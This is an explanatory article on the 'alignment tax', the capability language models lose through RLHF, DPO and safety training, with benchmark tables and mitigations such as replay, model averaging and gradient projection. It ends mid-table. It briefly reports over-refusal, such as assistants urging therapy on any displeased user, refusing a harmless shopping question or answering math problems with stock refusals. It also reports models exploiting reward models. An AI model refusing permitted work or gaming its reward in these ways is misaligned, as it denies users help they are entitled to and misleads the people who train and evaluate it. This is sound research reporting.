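# The alignment tax: what safety training costs language models in capability

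## What is an alignment tax, and how is it measured?

An alignment tax is the capability a language model loses when its developers train it to behave well. Companies that build chatbots train them to follow instructions, be useful and refuse requests that could cause harm. This training can make a model worse at other tasks, such as translation or reading comprehension. The size of the loss affects what developers will agree to do. The *alignment tax* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on AI risk, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. Under a maximal tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

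### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting pretrained or "base" model has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions.

OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, remains the usual reference for what follows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the base model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers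 used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights towards higher-scoring answers. Training against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

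A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that pursues its score for long enough can find answers that score well without being any better. Researchers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting too far. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this reward:

total reward = preference score − λ × D_KL(current model ‖ starting model)

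D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, here the model before reinforcement learning. In principle the penalty also limits how much the model can forget, but in this case it did very little. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1. By comparison, a one-point lead on their scale means that a person should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. They suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

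Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reasoning models get further training to write out a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of a solution, before they answer.

### The definition and where it came from

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a subtraction:

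alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after

The scores before and after safety training come from the same set of tests. A model whose score falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4 points, and one whose score rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3 points.

For multiple-choice tests, the score is the share of correct answers. For free-text answers, reading-comprehension tests often use F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced). If the reference is "Danube" and the model answers "river Danube", precision is one half, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. BLEU, used for translation, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations, and lowers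 the score if the output is too short. Both scores depend on exact wording, so a model that has learned to reply in friendly full sentences can lose points on correct answers.

The earliest use of "alignment tax" in Wiktionary's entry for the term comes from an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is merely competent. LessWrong's entry also includes extra developer time and computing power. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested the narrower question of whether alignment reduces language models' performance.

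### Early results: the sign changed with size

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a prompt instead of human feedback. It contained 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared test scores with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models do significantly worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (weights) did better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did. The researchers also warned that stronger interventions than a prompt might well reduce capability.

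The following year, Bai and colleagues at the same company tested a stronger intervention, RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness, on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They averaged each model's accuracy over seven sets of questions on general knowledge, common sense and story completion. Accuracy fell in the small models, a loss the researchers called a severe tax. The two largest models improved on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains only the question, and scored about the same as before on few-shot tests, where it also contains some solved examples.

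If solved examples are enough to erase the advantage, then RLHF had probably taught the large models to recognise what a question is asking for, rather than added knowledge. The coding results fit this reading, since RLHF raised the 52-billion-parameter model's score, but a suitable prompt raised the score of the code model without RLHF slightly more. Nearly all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model scored the small models on answers unlike those it was trained on. The small models' losses could therefore come from their size, the mismatched data, or both, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

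OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4, a very strong model for its time, before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%, a tax of −0.3 points. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially altered the model's capability, though scores on individual exams changed much more than the average.

| Exam | Questions | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Tax (points) |
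|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | 13.3 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | 8.9 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | 3.2 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | −12.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | −13.4 |
| Mean of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% | −0.3 |

Scores fell on fifteen exams and rose on thirteen. Much of this is probably noise, since the microeconomics score fell by only four questions and the AMC 12 score rose by only three. However, the mean gives every exam equal weight, and the score on the medical test, which has by far the most questions, fell by 3.2 points, or about 35 answers. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because how it sampled answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

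Small gaps like this are generally hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard test sets), which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 no longer separate the best models well, so a real tax could go unnoticed on them.

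### What the number depends on

Besides the exam average, OpenAI measured calibration before and after post-training. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model was highly calibrated and the post-trained model much less so. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, RLHF brought a large improvement. The same model therefore shows a tax of about zero on the exams, a clear loss in calibration and a clear gain on TruthfulQA. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the calibration loss as typical of post-training and attributes it to developers optimising for accuracy alone, although its direct evidence on this point is OpenAI's own report.

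The measured effect on calibration also depends on which model is used as the "before" model. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction fine-tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm. The aligned model therefore shows a large loss when compared with the pretrained model, but almost none when compared with the instruction-tuned model. It is not settled which stage does the damage, because *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with good calibration after SFT and worse calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO. That work trained a small Qwen model on right and wrong answers to set tasks, not on human preferences about behaviour, so it is evidence about the algorithms more than about alignment.

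Sun and colleagues' work shows how easily the baseline can shift. Their formula uses a pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning. Their results therefore measure the capability lost in another round of training and exclude any loss from earlier rounds, which is already reflected in the "before" score.

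The aim of the training also matters. Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT, whose scores fell on several public benchmarks, is the standard example of an alignment tax, but Bai and colleagues point out that its training did not include harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their name for a reward model) trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse also held. In an early version of their project, RLHF produced assistants that recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Their explanation was that a reply such as "I can't answer that" earns a good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, whereas helpfulness is hard to learn. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

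The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, the preference model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but only 1.5% at 52 billion. To isolate the capability lost to harmlessness training, researchers would start with a model trained only to be helpful and then train it to be harmless. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trains in that order, but most published before-and-after scores combine the effects of training for both aims.

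### The argument for a negative tax

Some writers argue that the alignment tax is negative, meaning that alignment training makes models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from 2024, claims this is true of nearly all leading models, and gives the example of GPT-4, which it describes as both better aligned and far more useful than its base model. The essay also argues that every major laboratory adopted RLHF, including some that it believes care little about alignment, and that they would be unlikely to have done so if it made their products worse.

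The argument relies on measuring capability by usefulness to people, and by that measure it is hard to dispute. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But RLHF optimises for human preference, so one would expect preference to rise whether or not scores on fixed tests of translation or arithmetic improve.

A reader of the essay made a related objection. RLHF raises performance "by the metric of what people prefer", the commenter wrote, but capability would probably rise further if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. On that view, RLHF as a whole has a negative tax, but its safety component has a positive one. A reply defending the essay said that refusals explain only a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection,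 because a large gain from learning to follow instructions can easily hide a smaller loss from learning to refuse. Another commenter argued that money spent on alignment still carries a tax if it would have bought more capability elsewhere, which the before-and-after scores can't test.

### Lost, hard to reach, or withheld

A lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability outright. Training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to this forgetting, because the weight changes that make a model safer also disturb weights that other skills rely on. They say that poor data, badly specified objectives, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks can also contribute.

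In other cases the ability is still there but harder to elicit. Askell and colleagues' prompt experiment is the clearest example. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt in place, but a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so removing it would have restored their performance. RLHF can have a similar effect because it narrows the range of what a model tends to write. Bai and colleagues note that on rigidly formatted tests, every permitted answer may then be one the model would hardly ever produce.

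At least part of the calibration loss seems to be of this kind. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 to state its confidence as part of its reply. The stated figures were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, even after a standard statistical correction of those probabilities. Some information about its own uncertainty had survived RLHF, but the usual measurement misses it because it uses only the assigned probabilities. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) improved the calibration of an overconfident DPO-trained Llama model through further fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence that the ability survived, since fine-tuning can also reteach a lost ability.

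Finally, a model may know the answer but refuse to give it. In an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version refused, saying it could not help people obtain harmful products. A later version suggested discount tobacconists and duty-free shops, with a health warning. An automatic grader would mark the refusal wrong, just as if the model had not known the answer. Researchers therefore need to count refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal, separately and exclude them from the scores when testing for forgetting.

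## How much ability does training on human preferences cost, and how much can be recovered?

Discussions of this question usually start with OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues published test scores for the model before and after each kind of training. They compared GPT-3 with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one using plain PPO and one using PPO-ptx, which also keeps training the model on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. OpenAI named the PPO-ptx version InstructGPT.

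### What InstructGPT lost

The largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation. SQuADv2 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with the facts in a passage. The scores below are F1 for reading comprehension and BLEU for translation, and are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters.

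| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |

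PPO lowered the zero-shot SQuADv2 score from 64.30 to 43.68, a loss of 20.62 points. With PPO-ptx, the score was 59.85, so 16.17 points, or 78% of the loss, were recovered. The paper's abstract calls the remaining regressions minimal, which is fair for the few-shot scores, but the zero-shot DROP score stayed at little more than half its original level.

PPO did raise zero-shot accuracy on RTE, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, from 56.3% to 70.4%. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense story completion, PPO lowered zero-shot accuracy from the original model's 78.1% to 74.3%, while PPO-ptx raised it to 80.7%.

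Much of the zero-shot loss on DROP probably comes from the form of the answers. A model trained only with SFT scored 15.79 zero-shot, so most of the drop appears without any reinforcement learning. With four solved passages in the prompt, the same model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27, so it could still do the task once it had seen what an answer should look like. The smaller models show a similar pattern. At 6 billion parameters, adding pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered none of the zero-shot loss on SQuADv2 (47.42 without the text, 47.23 with it), but it raised the few-shot score from 52.34 to 63.78, above GPT-3's 62.33.

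Solved examples in the prompt did not make up for the ability lost under plain PPO, whose few-shot scores at 175 billion parameters stayed 7 to 18 points below GPT-3's on all three tests. It is hard to say how much of this loss came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning, because PPO did not start from the SFT model in the comparison. OpenAI trained that SFT model for 16 passes over the example answers, while PPO started from a model trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

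The contractors' strong preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 changed little when OpenAI added the pretraining text. InstructGPT's scores are weak evidence about how much capability a model loses when it is taught to refuse, because the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness during training. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

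### How PPO-ptx limits the loss

PPO-ptx maximises this quantity:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning. The logarithm of their ratio is the KL penalty, and OpenAI set its weight, β, to 0.02.

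In the last term, z is a piece of pretraining text, and log π_RL(z) is higher when the model predicts that text better. OpenAI set γ, the weight on this term, to 27.8. For every episode of reinforcement learning (one prompt and one answer), the model also trained on eight pretraining examples. Plain PPO is the same objective with γ set to zero.

Raising β to hold the model closer to where it began is a simpler remedy, but it works less well. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference for the penalty. Even at β = 2.0, 100 times the default, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Setting γ to 20 or more repaired the losses on the same model. This is probably because the KL penalty only measures drift on answers to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range.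 The penalty does not directly limit changes in translation or reading comprehension if customers seldom ask for them.

Mixing in eight pretraining examples per episode to recover lost ability doubled the training time. With only four, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse as training went on. Even so, training the largest PPO-ptx model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

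### Forgetting and model averaging

Few developers outside the large companies have access to their base model's pretraining data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reduce the tax without that data. They treated the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting and compared methods that others had developed to reduce forgetting in general.

Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters whose pretraining data is public. They first tuned it to follow instructions, using ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Then they trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a method called rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model trained on the chosen answers. They measured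 the tax against the instruction-tuned model.

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while commonsense accuracy rose at first and then fell. In the charts that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, reading scores range from roughly 11 to 18 F1, while commonsense accuracy moves only between about 54% and 55%. Even the highest reading scores are low. The smallest GPT-3, less than half the size of the model Lin and colleagues tested, averaged about 35 on SQuADv2 and DROP in OpenAI's tests. The two groups may have set up the tests differently, but scores this low make it likely that answer format accounts for some of the change in reading scores.

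Lin and colleagues tried stopping the training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and penalising changes in the model's output. All of these reduced the tax and all of them reduced the reward. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from model averaging, which needs no further training:

averaged weights = α × (weights after RLHF) + (1 − α) × (weights before RLHF)

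Setting α to 1 gives the RLHF model, and setting it to 0 gives the instruction-tuned model. Averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty in the PPO experiments, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding about the penalty.

Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain why averaging two models' weights can produce a good model. The classifier relies on n features of its input, each of which is misleading with probability p. Suppose two models do similar tasks and share n₀ features. Either model alone has accuracy F((1 − p)√n), where F is an increasing function, and the averaged model has accuracy F((1 − p)√2·n/√(n + n₀)). If the models use exactly the same features, averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the quantity inside F is √2 times larger, because a wider set of features is less likely to fail all at once. If the tasks themselves are unrelated, averaging does not help,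 because one model's features carry no information about the other's task.

The early layers of a language model represent basic properties of words that matter for almost any task. Chatting politely and translating French use these layers in similar ways, so the theory predicts that averaging should help most there. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first eight layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same happened with models trained by PPO and DPO. The mathematics describes a one-layer classifier, so this experiment is better evidence for the method than the theory is.

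### Different ratios for different layers

The researchers then gave each block its own ratio, a method they call heterogeneous model averaging (HMA). They fixed the mean of the three ratios and searched for the combination that best preserved the RLHF model's behaviour, adjusting the ratios until the merged model assigned a high probability to about 2,000 of the RLHF model's best-scoring answers. The search needs no data from the benchmarks. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than dividing it into three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

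Applying HMA to Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, also raised its scores. Reading rose from 37.47 to 38.93, translation from 36.55 to 37.23, and commonsense accuracy from 66.34% to 66.55%. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. For a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the reading score rose by 1.3 points and the win rate by 0.2 points. These gains are small, and the comparison omits scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the tax HMA recovered.

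Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment, but this ratio is puzzling. In all their formulas α multiplies the weights from after RLHF, so a ratio of 0.2 produces a model that is 20% RLHF and 80% instruction-tuned. One would expect such a model to lose much of its reward. Either the model keeps surprisingly much of its reward, or the experiments applied α to the instruction-tuned weights instead. Their description of the code fits the formulas, but the Zephyr results, where a ratio of 0.2 raised the win rate, would be easier to understand if the ratio were reversed.

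### Averaging compared with replay

Replay means training on old data alongside new data, as PPO-ptx does. Because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, Lin and colleagues could compare replay with averaging. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation.

Their explanation is that the replay data covered too little of the pretraining data. The largest replay set held about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), four times the 400 million in the alignment data but only 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Some abilities may hardly appear in such a small sample. This seems plausible, although OpenAI also replayed a small sample and recovered more than two-thirds of the loss in translation. The two experiments differ in model size,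 training algorithm and the weight given to replay, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better in general.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of harmlessness training. Sun and colleagues come closer, because they started with chat models that could already follow instructions and trained them on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset. They also tested averaging, replay, and a new method that acts during training.

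### Steering safety training away from other skills

At each step of training, an algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on the current task. If the safety gradient partly points in a direction that increases the error on general tasks, following it will cost the model some general ability. Sun and colleagues remove that part. They compute gradients on small sets of general examples, convert them into perpendicular unit directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and subtract the safety gradient's component along each:

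new gradient = g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂ − …

Here g is the safety gradient and ⟨g, u₁⟩ measures how far it points along u₁. For a small step, the change in error on a general task is roughly the dot product of that task's gradient and the step, so a step at right angles to the gradient leaves the error almost unchanged. This holds only locally because the general gradients shift as the weights change, so the researchers recompute them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT.

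Llama3.1-8B lost a good deal of ability after training with SFT and then DPO. The table compares scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and StrongReject, which tests its safety on harmful requests. Replay here means mixing in 10,000 general chat examples rather than pretraining text.

| Llama3.1-8B | IFEval | Loss recovered | StrongReject | Safety gain kept |
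|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.28 | | 56.59 | |
| After, with no remedy | 43.25 | 0% | 99.87 | 100% |
| With averaging | 62.11 | 78% | 83.29 | 62% |
| With replay | 59.15 | 66% | 75.73 | 44% |
| With gradient projection | 57.67 | 60% | 94.48 | 88% |

Averaging recovered the most ability but lost more than a third of the safety gain, as one would expect from moving the weights back towards the original. Gradient projection recovered less ability but kept far more of the safety gain. Each row shows only one setting, and a different averaging ratio would have given a different balance between ability and safety. A fair comparison would therefore test the methods at equal safety, as Lin and colleagues did by plotting a range of ratios. LoRA made the tax worse here, with an IFEval score of 16.82, although it reduced the tax in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

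On Qwen2.5-7B, trained with SFT alone, projection did better, recovering 82% of the IFEval loss and keeping 93% of the gain on StrongReject. But on AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding with deliberately misleading wording, safety training had lowered the score from 77.55 to 69.48, and projection raised it only to 69.72.

The method mainly protects the abilities that researchers choose to represent in the examples. With DPO and only examples of helpful answers, the Qwen model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.33% before safety training to 1.94%. Examples about truthfulness brought the SimpleQA score to 3.17%, but the IFEval score fell. Using both kinds gave the best balance. The extra computation is moderate. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

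### A tax that falls on one task

Most of these studies report one training run per setting. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) ran the same DPO training eight times with different random seeds, and chose the main analysis before running six of them. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, already trained with SFT on questions about company financial filings. Yuan tested it on three tasks with 160 questions each.

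Accuracy at extracting a company's ticker symbol, section and date from a passage fell by 0.55 points, which counts as no change under the study's rules. Accuracy at writing structured calls to software tools fell by 3.52 points. On the third task, sorting each query into one of five categories, accuracy fell by 30.16 points, from 93.75% to 63.59%. All eight runs showed a large loss on this task, with final accuracy ranging from 48.8% to 76.9%.

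Yuan states that the study does not cover safety or refusal, so these results don't measure how much capability safety training removes. The preference data favored long, detailed answers about financial filings over shortened ones with the figures removed, and correct tool choices over wrong ones. The study is evidence about what DPO can do to a narrow skill that the preference data leaves out. That omission doesn't fully explain the loss, because the data also left out the extraction task and the model kept that ability.

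The training objective already included a term meant to keep the preferred answers likely, but the model still got worse at sorting. Yuan did not run the training without that term, so its effect is unknown. Midway through training, the model invented category names, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", in about 20% of its answers. By the end this had fallen to about 11%, but the model chose the wrong one of the five real categories more often than before.

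The study also shows how strict scoring can make a model appear to lose ability. Midway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to drop to 61.6%. The model had started to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. Once the scoring accepted both, accuracy was 98.8%.

### Adding alignment before post-training

Another approach is to put some of the alignment into pretraining, so that less depends on later changes to the weights. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. Adding the synthetic documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and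 from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. Average accuracy on seven capability tests was 49% without the synthetic documents, 45% with them throughout pretraining, and 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Some tests showed larger drops. With the documents present throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which offers two answers to questions about everyday physical tasks, leaving it close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the documents late avoided most of the loss on ARC-Easy but lowered accuracy on MMLU from 53% to 47%.

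Tice and colleagues call the loss in capability minimal, and they may be right about the average. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so they trained only one model per condition and could not measure how much scores vary between otherwise identical runs. The order of the training data also differed between the baseline and the models given documents throughout training. A two-point gap could easily be chance, but the 11-point losses on ARC-Easy and PIQA are harder to dismiss.

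## Does safety training make reasoning models worse at reasoning?

Training a model to write long chains of thought makes it better at mathematics and science, but it also tends to undo earlier safety training, so developers have to teach the model to refuse harmful requests again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that this second round of safety training caused a large drop in reasoning accuracy, which they named the safety tax.

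### The experiment behind the term

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that its developers made by training the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions. They fine-tuned all of its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared two versions of this data. In DirectRefusal, which they created, the same short thought comes before every refusal. The other version, a sample from the dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented in *SafeChain*, has a long chain of thought before each answer.

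The reasoning tests were AIME24 (30 competition math problems), GPQA (198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 math problems). To test safety, the researchers gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a moderation model to judge the answers.

| s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
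| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.91 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.64 points, so the model ended up worse at these tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7.09 points. Almost half of that loss comes from AIME24, where the score fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three questions.

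The researchers repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models that share the same Qwen base, measuring accuracy on GPQA alone.

| Model | Training | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.56 | 50.7% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.3% |
| | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.49 | 29.5% |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.2% |
| | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.5% |

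SafeChain training reduced LIMO-32B's correct GPQA answers by 16 without improving its safety. An example from s1.1-32B looks similar. Asked for "the f word" in Spanish, the original model found it after more than 700 words of reasoning. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but gave the wrong word.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues tested too narrow a range of models and training methods to support their claim that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. All three models had the same base and went through the same safety training, which included no reasoning problems or harmless requests. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that trains for harmlessness and reasoning together.

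The size of the tax is also uncertain. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the earlier study's training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of passes. GPQA accuracy fell by about as much as in the earlier study, from 60.1% to 35.4%. But MATH500 accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 74.4%, a loss of 18 points compared with 43 before. The two studies scored answers differently, which may explain part of the gap.

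Jiang and colleagues reported that training on their SafeChain dataset improved safety and preserved performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues say their results contradict this, but the two set-ups differ. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, including harmless requests, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues also trained two small models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, using SafeChain answers written by a larger model in that family. The one R1 model in Huang and colleagues' study answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly after SafeChain training, which fits Jiang and colleagues' findings.

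A broader test gave mixed results. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used SafeChain to train seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.1 points for three models, changed by at most 0.6 points for another three and rose by 2.6 points for the last. Both Qwen-based R1 models were among the three that hardly changed.

### Two explanations for the loss

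One explanation is that a model trained on thousands of refusals with the same brief reasoning may learn to stop reasoning early on any question. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by deleting the reasoning from the refusals in their training data while leaving it in the answers to harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy fell from 67.57% to 64.1%. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model, but say the experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism.

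Some of the lost points may also come from refusals. Xie and colleagues compared a model's answers to MATH500 problems before and after DirectRefusal training and found little overlap in wording. They attribute this to stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question". A model that gives such replies to mathematics problems may still be able to solve them. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues counted refusals separately in their reasoning scores.

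Long safety reasoning does not seem necessary for safety. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* that short or template-based reasoning worked about as well. Shortness alone can't explain the tax, because two of the remedies below use equally short refusals and lose little or no accuracy.

The other explanation is a distribution gap, meaning that the safety data is unlike what the model would write itself. Training on such text changes the weights more, so the model forgets more. Huang and colleagues suggested this to explain why SafeChain reduced the R1 model's reasoning ability so little, though they noted that SafeChain also improved that model's safety less.

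Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, write safety data for each other. Training on the R1 model's data lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy by 22.6 points, while training on its own data lowered it by half a point. But the R1 model is a weaker reasoner, so its data may have been worse as well as different.

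### Rewriting the safety data

If the gap is the cause, rewriting the data in the model's own style should help. Xie and colleagues do this with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). They prompt the target model to rewrite each chain of thought and each refusal from an existing dataset in its own words. They then filter the rewrites, restoring the original text where a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and fine-tune the model on the result.

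DGR was tested on DirectRefusal and on two other sets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which contain more explicit reasoning about harm. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests and, in the last column, the share of safe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

| Model and dataset | Before | Original data | DGR | Loss recovered | Safe on jailbreaks, original → DGR |
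|---|---|---|---|---|---|
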